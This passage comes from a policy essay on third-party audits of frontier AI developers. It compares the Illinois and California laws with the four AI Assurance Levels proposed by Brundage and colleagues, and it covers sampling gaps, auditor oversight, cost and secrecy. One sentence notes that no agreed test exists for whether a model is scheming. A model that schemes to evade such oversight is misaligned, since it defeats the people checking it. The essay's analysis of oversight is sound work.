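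The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary, but Congress may go further. A bipartisan group of representatives including Lori Trahan introduced a federal AI bill in July, according to MLex (2026), and Crowell & Moring expect the new majorities in Congress to push for legislation. If a federal rule requires equivalent or stricter audits and incident reporting, Illinois can let companies comply with it instead of the state's own requirements.

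### The four AI Assurance Levels

None of the state laws specifies how far an auditor should trust the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. At higher levels, the auditor takes less for granted and readers can have more confidence in the result.

At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best current practice in January 2026 and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. A level 1 audit could find a dangerous ability in a model the company supplied for testing, but it would probably miss a problem in a model the company never mentioned.

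At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An auditor at this level might notice that staff used a model internally before its safety tests were complete. METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems closer to this level, while Transluce's six weeks with a handful of OpenAI's models look more like level 1. An Illinois audit would have some of level 2's breadth, but the auditor might still have to take much of the evidence on trust.

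Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, according to Brundage and colleagues. At these levels, auditors would check all relevant systems and processes while assuming less and less about the company's honesty. At level 4, they could rule out deception serious enough to affect their conclusions. If Wirecard had been audited to this standard, the auditor would not have accepted a trustee's word for the bank balances. In an AI company, the auditor would have to establish that the list of training runs was complete, perhaps by accounting for all the computing hardware.

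The proposal also differs from the Illinois law in the access it would give auditors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and see how the company allocates its computing power, as well as read documents. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could see the most sensitive material on site, under strict confidentiality agreements. An AI system could analyse material too sensitive even for that and give the auditor a summary. This would protect the secrets but would be less reliable, as METR's use of AI to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts showed.

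An audit can go out of date within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. They propose new reviews after major releases and serious incidents, with automated checks in between. Under the Illinois law, a developer could release several new models between yearly audits.

### Which sampling weaknesses the rules repair

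The Illinois law does the most to bring neglected parts of a company into the audit. Because the framework must cover internal use, an audit of public products alone would be incomplete. But the law does not require the company to give the auditor a complete list of its models, training runs and internal uses. An auditor could argue that computing records are "reasonably necessary" to check for missing ones, and the company could disagree. The definition of a frontier model also excludes models below the computing threshold, even if they have wide permissions inside the company.

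The law also leaves the selection of projects to the auditor, who must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors could draw on established sampling rules, but those rules do not cover questions such as how many transcripts to read. An auditor could meet the requirement by checking only the examples the company offered. Requiring auditors to choose some records at random, as the PCAOB chooses some of its inspections, would make the selection harder to predict. The auditor should also draw from the whole past year, since the company will know roughly when the audit is due.

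The Illinois Act prohibits companies from retaliating against employees who work on serious safety risks and report dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. These recipients do not include outside auditors. The Act also guarantees the auditor access to materials but does not mention interviews. An engineer who knows that a test was skipped therefore has a clearer legal route to report it to the attorney general than to the auditor.

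The rules are weakest on checking the auditors themselves. Illinois has no body that inspects their work. In California, the agency can investigate a registered auditor after a complaint, remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. But a company that receives a lenient audit is unlikely to complain. The auditor's employees might, and AB 1405 protects them if they do. Auditors must also keep the evidence behind their results for 10 years, so someone could re-examine it later.

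Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. The experiment in Gujarat suggests going further, with a central body that assigns auditors and repeats some of their checks without warning. If ten AI companies had yearly audits, repeating parts of two audits each year would match the 20% rate used in Gujarat.

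### The case against mandatory audits

The Illinois requirement is contentious among some industry groups, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* reports that industry associations including TechCA opposed California's register of auditors.

One objection is cost. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version of the register. If 50 auditors had to cover the lower figure through fees, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a small nonprofit could hardly afford. The state could pay part of the cost. Cost is a weaker objection for developers, at least in Illinois, where the audit requirement applies only to companies with over $500 million in revenue.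 Even a $5 million audit would cost the smallest of them less than 1% of revenue.

The risk of exposing secrets is a more serious problem. Every outsider who sees a developer's security measures or training methods could leak them or be hacked by a spy. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and people hired to test their security. Having auditors read the material on site reduces the risk. But the restrictions that protect secrets best, such as a ban on notes, are likely to make an auditor miss more. Lawmakers cannot avoid that trade-off, but they could require the auditor to report how the restrictions affected the work.

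Much of what Illinois requires can be audited without solving open scientific problems. If a developer has promised in its framework to run a particular test before each release, an auditor can check the date of every test against the date of the release. Such an audit shows only that the company kept its promises, and it would be dangerous to treat it as evidence that the models are safe. Others may object that the methods are too immature, since nobody has an agreed way to test whether a model is scheming. An audit that reduces safety to a list of boxes could also give false reassurance, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise".

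There may also be too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues regard expanding their number without lowering quality as one of the most urgent tasks. Auditing frontier developers alone would take few people. If ten companies each needed six auditors for four months, 20 people working full time could do the work in a year. Finding 20 who understand frontier models and are independent of the companies that build them is harder. Illinois lawmakers moved the start of the requirement from 2027 to 2028, which gives auditors more time to recruit and train. A guaranteed market should attract more firms, but in Gujarat competition between auditors drove the price below the cost of a proper audit.

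Companies might also respond to a legal requirement by offering only what the law demands. METR's access at Anthropic is already broader than what Illinois will guarantee, and Anthropic could replace it with a yearly visit to a reading room. But a company with something to hide can refuse voluntary access, as countries can refuse the Additional Protocol. A legal minimum would matter most for such companies. Lawmakers could encourage the others to go beyond it by counting broader voluntary assessments towards the yearly audit.
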